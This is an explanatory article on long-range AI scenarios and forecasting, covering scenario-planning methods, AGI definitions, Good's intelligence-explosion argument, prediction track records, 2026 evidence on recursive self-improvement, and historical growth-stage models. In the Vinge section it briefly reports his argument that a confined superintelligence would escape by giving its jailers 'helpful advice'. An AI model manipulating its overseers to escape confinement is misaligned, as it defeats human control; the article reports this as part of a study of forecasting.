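# Long-range scenarios for the transition to advanced AI and their use in research and policy

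## What a long-range scenario is

A long-range scenario describes a course of events from the present to a distant state of the world. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), that state is usually one in which machines have matched or overtaken people, and the scenario covers who builds the machines, who controls them, and what happens to everybody else along the way. A forecast, by contrast, gives a probability and a date, as in "There is a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2035", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Anyone can check the forecast in 2035, provided people agree on what would count as AGI. A scenario with the same ending might begin in 2029, when an AI company hands most of its programming to its own systems. Its research speeds up, two rivals copy the arrangement within months, and a government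 moves officials into the leading laboratory after spies steal its software. By 2035 the company has a system that can do almost any office job. The writer of such a scenario claims only that events could happen this way and that each step helps explain the next.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen as told. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), a survey of the techniques in use, describes the probability tree, in which the chance of reaching an end point by a given path is the product of the chances of the branches along it. A story of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier steps have happened, therefore has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true in full. The end state may be much likelier than that, since other routes may lead to it. Detail also makes a story easier to picture, so a reader may wrongly find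 it more believable than a bare forecast of the end state.

A scenario's detail shows how one event could lead to another. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario writing, the early practitioners Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causal processes and decision points. A decision point is a place where somebody could have chosen otherwise, and the forecast "40 per cent by 2035" contains none.

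### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question their user wants answered: "What will happen?" (predictive), "What can happen?" (explorative), or "How can a specific target be reached?" (normative). AI 2027, a dated story from the AI Futures Project, is mostly predictive. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote a set of explorative scenarios, several year-by-year stories about advanced AI to which it deliberately attached no likelihoods. AI 2040, which was written as a recommendation, is normative.

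Writers of normative scenarios often work backwards from an imagined future. Bishop and colleagues describe how John Anderson asked engineers at the American space agency NASA to suppose that a one-day trip to Jupiter had already taken place. The engineers worked out what technologies the trip must have required, then what those technologies had required, and so on back to the present. This gave them a list of research they could start on, although it was unlikely to make a one-day trip possible.

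The borders between the types are loose. Börjeson and colleagues include predictive work because practitioners use the word "scenario" that widely, though they concede that Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call such work a scenario at all. Predictive and explorative scenarios can look exactly alike on the page, but they carry different obligations. A predictive scenario is a forecast with a story attached, so its writer should give readers odds and be willing to be wrong. Writers of explorative scenarios don't have to do either.

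### From nuclear war to oil

Kahn introduced the method in the 1950s at RAND, a research corporation that advised the American military. His first subject was nuclear war, and he urged his readers to "think the unthinkable". No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so he had no record to extrapolate from. Writers on superhuman machines are in much the same position. Bishop and colleagues classify his approach as "genius forecasting", meaning the judgement of a clever and well-informed person without a formal method to support it. The label also fits much of the later writing on AI.

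Pierre Wack, an economist and former magazine editor, brought the idea into business at the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In the 1960s, Shell planned with six-year forecasts. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), his account of what followed, he wrote that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, and that this makes them dangerous because they fail at the turning points, when a company most needs them. When Shell asked a dozen of its businesses to look fifteen years ahead, Wack's group tried Kahn's technique on France. By September 1972, he and his colleagues were working for the whole company and showing its top managers a set of scenarios in which oil-producing countries held back supply and prices rose steeply. The oil embargo of autumn 1973 established the method's reputation.

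### Building a set from two uncertainties

The French exercise of 1970 was based on whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be plentiful or scarce, and whether the French government would open a market it had largely reserved for national companies. These two uncertainties, with two outcomes each, gave four scenarios. Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) later made this two-by-two matrix so popular that many consultants know no other technique.

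An AI example shows the steps. Suppose that a government wants to know what to prepare for over the next ten years. Its planners first list the forces at work and pick two that matter a great deal and whose outcome nobody knows. (The British government's workshop guide, *Scenarios*, allows 45 to 60 minutes for this, after an earlier meeting has produced the candidates.) They might take two from CFG's list. One is whether AI systems become able to speed up AI research and development at least threefold. The other is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models. Then they cross the two:

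| | No binding agreement | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **AI speeds up AI research threefold or more** | Companies and states race, each afraid that a pause will hand the lead to a rival | A few licensed developers go on under inspection, and others try to evade it |
| **It does not** | AI spreads as an ordinary commercial product, and governments treat its harms one at a time | Governments police a danger that has not arrived, while firms press for release from the rules |

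The planners then develop each of the four cells into a story with actors, motives and dates, and give it a memorable name. For each story, they ask what they would wish they had done beforehand if they found themselves in that world. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual tests of quality. A scenario should be plausible, which means only that it can happen. It should also be internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand, and a challenge to the organisation's expectations. The stories in a set should differ in structure instead of being variations on one base case.

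The last step is to look for early signs of each story, so that the planners can tell which way the world is heading. For the upper row of the table, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and its human authors checked, gives two signs: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a slow course. For the right-hand column, the planners might watch for draft treaty texts or the first joint inspections.

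Nearly all the judgement goes into choosing the axes. Bishop and colleagues credit the matrix to Wack, though he thought poorly of his French result, in which crossing obvious uncertainties had produced strategies that were "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting". He came to value a question the exercise had raised by accident, about which parts of the future are uncertain and which are already determined by past events. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later. Shell's planners looked for similarly predictable developments in oil. They sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend the revenue, and found none with plenty of both. The countries with the most oil had the least reason to pump it fast. A steep rise in price, which had looked like one possibility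 among several, now looked close to inevitable. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably what Sarma and colleagues call inputs with real predictive signal, such as trends in computing power and capital investment, although these are much less settled than rain that has already fallen.

*Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) found that practitioners of the same school interpret the matrix in significantly different ways. The matrix is also limited to two dimensions. Planners who want more can use morphological analysis, in which they list any number of uncertainties and build each scenario by picking one outcome for each. The number of combinations grows quickly, and five uncertainties with three outcomes each already give 243. CFG used nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, then discarded most of them and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

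Choosing which scenarios to drop requires the same kind of judgement that the matrix method concentrates in the choice of axes. CFG dropped arms races without automated AI research because it thought them unrealistic. It also dropped worlds in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. It said these worlds were not unlikely, but that misuse was more relevant to policy. The number of disasters in the published set is therefore a very poor measure of risk.

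### The terms that AI scenarios rely on

Even a simple forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues distinguish eight definitions, including a system that does "most economically valuable work" at human level, a system that equals the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. In early 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions, expected it in about 2033.

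Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. This is a much higher bar than AGI, since a system might do every job as well as a competent professional without surpassing the leading mathematicians. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. The hard case for scenario writers is what CFG calls scalable alignment, a method that still works when the system is so capable that people can no longer give it accurate feedback. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might meet this definition, but a war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would not.

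Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and either superintelligence or an economy that AI has transformed. Two measures of its speed are in use, one based on elapsed time and the other on economic output. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used elapsed time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic output. By his measure, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

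Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense is fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years is growing at about 19 per cent a year; at the 3 per cent or so of recent decades, doubling takes some 23 years. Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can also classify the same events differently. If a laboratory goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in two years while the wider economy barely changes, and output then doubles within a year, the takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast on Christiano's. If AI somewhat short of human level doubles output over four years, and one system then reaches human level and passes it within a week, the takeoff is slow for Christiano but fast for Bostrom. CFG also measures elapsed time, but from an earlier starting point. It calls a takeoff discontinuous if a developer gets from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less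 than a month.

### Predicting, preparing and persuading

People write scenarios to predict events, to prepare for them, or to persuade somebody of something, and success means something different in each case.

A forecaster's predictions have to come true about as often as the stated odds imply. Shell's 1972 scenarios had the direction right but the date wrong, since Wack's group expected the disruption in 1975, when an oil-price agreement was due for renegotiation. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review played down the error, arguing that Shell's scenario planning was never really about prediction. Forecasts about AGI are harder to test. A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 40 per cent, so testing requires a series of resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses.

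People can use a scenario to prepare without agreeing on how likely it is. Defence planners work out a response to a war over Taiwan before they agree on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want officials to use AGI forecasts in the same way, to identify situations that are plausible, serious and not yet provided for. A scenario that never happens can still be useful if studying it left people better prepared for what did happen, but this is difficult to show. *The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's handbook, lists avoiding bad ideas among the benefits of such work, but says the connection is hard to prove afterwards. Shell's reputation for having been ready for the 1973 oil crisis, for example, rests heavily on the testimony of the man who ran its planning.

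Wack himself ended up using scenarios to persuade. To change how managers saw the world, he deliberately gave them a scenario that he considered next to impossible. It showed that Shell's existing plans would work only if rich new oil finds came in every region at once, producing countries were happy to drain their reserves to suit customers, and no war or accident interrupted supply. His group called it the "three-miracles" scenario. It got the managers' attention, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack considered that a failure and redesigned the set of scenarios.

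Much current scenario work has aims closer to his than to a forecaster's. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers, 21 of them mainly about AI, and found five purposes, from learning what the people affected by a technology need to provoking ethical reflection. The five included anticipating threats but not forecasting what will happen. A scenario meant to persuade should be judged on whether its message is true as well as on whether it changes minds, because a gripping story can move people towards a false belief as easily as towards a true one. Barnett and colleagues quote the researcher Cynthia Selin: "in the end scenarios are always selective and political". A reader of a persuasive scenario therefore has to ask what its author left out and whether the argument holds without the story.

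## First predictions of machines surpassing humans, 1965–2005

Most scenarios about advanced AI include a stage at which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The argument for that stage comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good gave a first version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that the date would be 1978. He also thought that if an American and a Russian machine met at a summit, they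 would presumably decide to merge, and he offered this as a possible route to world government.

The version that people still quote came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
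2. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes people at every intellectual activity, so it designs machines better than they do.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, which can design a better one again, and so on.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, and *AI 2027* both rely on a version of this argument.

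The first step is hard to dispute, and the second is true by definition. The third is plausible too, since a better designer than the people who built the first machine should be able to improve on their work. But to get from an endless series of better machines to an explosion, Good needed a premise he did not state, namely that the returns to further research do not shrink faster than the researchers' ability grows.

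Suppose that the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and that its first redesign adds 10 points. Everything then depends on how large each later improvement is compared with the one before it:

| Each improvement, relative to the last | Score after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 174 | 360 | 1,967 |
| The same | 150 | 200 | 300 |
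| 0.8 times | 134 | 145 | 149 |

In the bottom row, all three of Good's steps hold and every machine designs a better successor, but the score never reaches 150, however many rounds pass. Faster rounds would only bring the score close to 150 sooner.

Good had seen part of this difficulty in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" that would leave machines "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as translation and searching information. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An associate editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. This is the more serious worry, because improvements can shrink even without a ceiling if each discovery is harder to make than the last. Decades later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky restated Good's argument as a question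 about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", and still called it an open problem.

### Vinge and the limits of foresight

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's paragraph at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that Good had captured the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

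Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Developers might build a computer that was "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman being. People might become so closely linked to computers that they themselves counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge based his forecast mainly on that trend, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar thirty-year predictions for the past thirty years.

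Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Some scientists suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people assumed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because designers would fail to automate their increasingly complex work. There would be some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". The speed of individual processors did flatten in the mid-2000s, but engineers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors in parallel.

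Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests changes in the world itself, whereas people can test ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left the lower animals. He was more troubled by the prospect of minds that were different in kind, not just faster. He doubted that a dog's mind running a thousand times faster would reach a single human insight in a thousand years, and people might be just as unable to imagine a mind of a higher kind than their own.

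Vinge did not apply this literally, which would have ruled out any scenario that continues past the Singularity. He argued that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its jailers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also argued that competition would defeat any ban, and that human extinction was possible. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with him on an email list whether people could understand such beings at all. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Scenario writers are probably in a similar position, so their claims about who ends up in control may survive Vinge's objection even if their detailed accounts of how that happens do not.

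### Moravec's descendants and Kurzweil's curve

Vinge took his hardware trend from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work, then scaling the result up to the whole brain. According to Vinge, most participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

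Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's children, who would inherit human culture and carry it further than humans could. He saw no more reason to resent this than to resent any other child's success. Some people might join the machines by transferring their minds into them. His scenario requires only that machines keep improving while human brains stay much the same, not that there be an intelligence explosion.

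The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalized the trend into a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that progress speeds up because each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next. When one technology is exhausted, as vacuum tubes were, another replaces it and the trend continues. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing with it in writing could not tell it from a person. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. By then, he calculated, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

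Both dates are still in the future. The weak point in the reasoning is the step from computing power to intelligence. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish "grind", progress that comes reliably from work and money, from insight, which nobody knows how to schedule. Chips get cheaper through grind. A forecaster who predicts a date for AI from the price of chips therefore has to show that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many had not done so.

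### Ninety-five predictions

They mainly checked forecasts in bulk. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level ability. The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If somebody gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it without adjustment. He had to use judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date.

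The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts to see how far away each group thought AI was. About a third of each group (21 of the 62 and 13 of the 33) expected it in 16 to 25 years. The graphs for the two groups were almost identical, and both closely matched the graph for 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that expertise did not improve such forecasts, and many people have since repeated the claim.

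Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column with 62 entries recorded how a prediction had been justified, and "expert authority" meant roughly that it rested on expert intuition without further argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the same forecasters by profession. AI Impacts reports the results in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everybody else. These differences do not show that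 any group was right. AGI researchers may expect AGI early because they know more, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it early.

The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because only fairly short-range forecasts had had time to fail by 2012. This problem has less effect on the evidence from clustering. If forecasters in 1965 and 2005 had both been following evidence about the same event, the later group should have placed it closer to their own time. Many in both periods placed it about twenty years away, which suggests that the date depended more on what felt reasonable to say than on evidence. Armstrong and Sotala tested another popular explanation, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Most forecasters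 also had no way to learn from their errors, since they would wait decades to find out whether they were right. The dates have been unstable in larger surveys too. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

None of this is much evidence about mechanisms. Good was wrong about 1978, and he was wrong in 1965 to think an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. But he also expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", to do much of its work in parallel, and to learn from examples and from positive and negative reinforcement. This describes the leading systems of the 2020s fairly well. Neither his wrong dates nor his luck with the engineering strengthens or weakens his argument about machines improving machines, and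 the premise he left out of it has to be tested separately.

### Testing the feedback argument in 2026

Nobody could test it while machines did no AI research. By 2026 they did a good deal, and in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether the feedback was strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI abilities would grow faster and faster even if the laboratories added no staff or chips. Full automation of research would not guarantee it. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become so much harder to find that steady progress has required ever more researchers, and automated researchers might meet the same problem.

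The calculation rests on algorithmic efficiency, which is high when developers need little computing power to train a model to a given level. In recent years, efficiency has roughly tripled annually while the laboratories roughly tripled their research inputs, so each tripling of inputs has produced one tripling of efficiency. Tripling efficiency raises a model by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must raise research productivity enough to have the same effect as another tripling of inputs. This requires about 15 per cent more research productivity per point, in the logarithmic terms that the economists use. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points less than double research productivity. Growth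 below the threshold slows down, though it need not approach a fixed limit as the 0.8 series does.

On these figures the loop was not self-sustaining, but it appeared to be getting stronger. The 9 per cent is uncertain because it is based on how much faster engineers reported working with AI. Estimates of that speed-up range from 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers to about 4 times in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in efficiency, each unit of effort achieves less than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

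The laboratories' own measures mostly show how much their staff use AI. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary of a report by Anthropic, Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Engineers who merge eight times as much code do not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries, and spending measures the resources put into research rather than its results.

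METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment that measured research output. It used a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The programmers had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to try to improve on an already highly optimised record. AI agents had so far contributed only a little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots helping with an apple harvest. Several well-known researchers think that the agents are taking only the low-hanging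 fruit, the easiest improvements. If so, later gains will be smaller than the early ones suggest.

Rapid progress alone does not show whether AI self-improvement is amplifying itself. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes this feedback with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effect of each small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. In his basic model, more money and chips speed up progress without changing this number, so a laboratory can advance very fast while below 1. A laboratory can also pass 1 and show nothing unusual for a while. Improvements that spread between companies can push the whole industry above 1 even while each company on its own remains below it.

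An acceleration might also stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, where even a perfect AI engineer could only double the efficiency. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect, and AI might become much better at tuning algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Two of these researchers, in METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to measure how much research productivity rises when the model improves, which is still unknown, and they have asked the laboratories to publish what they spend on running AI for research.

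## Dividing history into stages, from growth modes to Life 3.0

The evidence from AI laboratories covers only a few years, but some writers have divided far longer periods into stages and asked what might begin the next one. The economist Robin Hanson defined his stages by how fast the economy grew, Kurzweil by what carries information, and the physicist Max Tegmark by how much of itself a form of life can design. Evolutionary biologists have their own scheme, which is a useful check on the other three because they did not devise it to make a point about machines.

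### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) tried to describe human economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth. Within each period, or "mode", the economy doubles at a fixed interval, which becomes much shorter in the next mode. Nobody recorded output for most of that history, so Hanson used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long had reasoned that most people lived close to subsistence until the last few centuries, so output rose roughly in step with population. Hanson had 54 data points, the earliest from 2 million BC, and three modes fitted them with an average error of 1.7 per cent. He added the growth of the largest animal brains over the past 550 million years as a rough guide to growth before humans.

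| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up on the row above | Next doubling time if that speed-up happens again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Forager economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

Each speed-up is the ratio of one doubling time to the next, so 224,000 divided by 909 gives 246, and 909 divided by 6.3 gives 144. Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these. Since 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, another 246-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to 1.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. Hanson called such results fantastic, but pointed out that a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

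On his account, a new mode begins as a small sector that grows much faster than everything around it and keeps up its pace as it takes over. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that no single industry is now large enough to start a new mode. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human labour might start one. He expected those machines to be computer copies of human brains.

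The estimate of one to two weeks is much less precise than it looks. If Hanson is right that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, the next one has a one in four chance of being larger than all three earlier ones and the same chance of being smaller, so there is a 50 per cent chance that it falls outside their range. If brain size does not belong in the series, only two earlier cases remain and the chance rises to two in three.

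Hanson also fitted the data with four modes, almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent). The extra mode falls between farming and industry and has a doubling time of 58 years. This version puts the next doubling time between about three weeks and four years. He preferred the three-mode version, although it did worse in his own test. With only data up to 1900, the four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

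Growth since 2000 does not support the three-mode version either. It has output doubling every 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never reached. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the gap by saying that the change from farming to industry was still under way and would reach its midpoint in 2020. His formula implies that output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but it took about 19 years to double from 2000 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson started from the observed 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months.

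The date of the next mode is even less certain. Hanson calculated that it should have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode brought as much growth as one or the other of the two modes before it. If the industrial mode instead has as many doublings as brain size did, the date is 2072.

Roodman's own model has no stages. The growth rate is proportional to total output raised to a power, which he estimates at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. This rule fits 12,000 years of data well enough that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a single long-run trend. In the model, output also reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman accepts that this is physically impossible, but takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could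 collapse as well as accelerate. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1 per cent a year.

The doubling times that Christiano lists in *Hyperbolic growth* also look more like a gradual acceleration than a series of steps. From the year 0, output took about 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doublings since 1975 have taken 20 years or more. But a smooth curve fits the Industrial Revolution less well. In a discussion of Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman reported that his model, fitted only to data up to 1700, gave about a one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He allowed that growth may speed up in episodes. Better data might show which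 view is right, but Hanson himself, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

In all these accounts, growth has sped up by very large factors before, so it is not safe to assume that it will stay near 3 per cent a year for the next century. The historical record alone does not show that AI would cause the next change, and it cannot establish the change's date or speed. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

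### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, starts much earlier, with the formation of atoms, and follows information instead of output. In his first epoch, the structure of matter holds the information. DNA holds it in the second, patterns of neurons in the third, and the designs of human technology in the fourth. He places the start of the Singularity in the fifth epoch, when people merge with their technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth through the rest of the universe, which "wakes up". His 2024 book still describes the fifth epoch in the future tense, in an extract published by the bookseller Ex Libris.

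The sequence applies his law of accelerating returns to the whole of history, with DNA producing brains and brains producing technology. There is a reason for the order of the first four stages, since brains could not have evolved without an earlier way of storing the plan for them. But that does not mean technology must produce a further stage, or that people would be part of it.

To support his claim that evolution accelerates, Kurzweil graphs important events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. He also combines fifteen lists from different sources to show that he has not picked convenient events, and finds much the same line.

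But people who compile such lists know more about recent events than about distant ones. Anyone who chose events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago would get a straight line whatever the true pace of change. A scholar in 1500 who chose events the same way would have got a line pointing to 1500. All fifteen lists could share this bias, so their agreement does not rule it out.

### Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

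Tegmark set out his three stages in *Life 3.0* (2017). In an extract published in Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, he defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". A living thing's hardware is its body, including its brain, and its software is the information and skills it uses to decide what to do.

Life 1.0 evolves both its hardware and its software. Many bacteria, for example, swim towards sugar by changing direction if the sugar level has dropped in the last couple of seconds. They inherit this rule in their DNA and cannot learn a different one. Life 2.0 also has an evolved body, but it designs much of its software by learning. A girl who discovers that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once, whereas bacteria need many generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic. Learning also lets people know far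 more than they could inherit. Tegmark estimates that human DNA holds about a gigabyte of information and the connections in an adult brain about 100 terabytes. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, would design its hardware as well as its software.

Tegmark admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. Mice can learn, but most of what they learn disappears when they die, so he classifies them as Life 1.1. One review, *Life 3.0, by Max Tegmark*, puts everything from the bacterium *E. coli* to the bonobo in Life 1.0. In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a podcast interview, Tegmark suggested that people might count as 2.1 because they can fit themselves with pacemakers, artificial knees and cochlear implants. These devices mostly restore what a healthy body already does. His examples of a dramatic upgrade are growing ten times taller and acquiring a brain a thousand times bigger. In *The dangerous allure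 of advanced AI*, the physicist Keating (2018) asks whether there is any difference between Life 3.1 and Life 3.1415. The decimals imply a scale, but Tegmark gives no way to measure a position on it.

Gene editing shows that the scheme is also unclear about who does the designing. If parents have doctors correct one of their daughter's genes before birth, she has not designed anything herself. But Tegmark counts a child's education as design even though family and teachers choose most of it, so he should count the corrected gene too. The designer is then humanity as a whole. Correcting one gene is about as big a change as getting a pacemaker, except that her children could inherit it. If people learned to rewrite large parts of the genome and could predict the results, humanity would qualify as Life 3.0 without AI.

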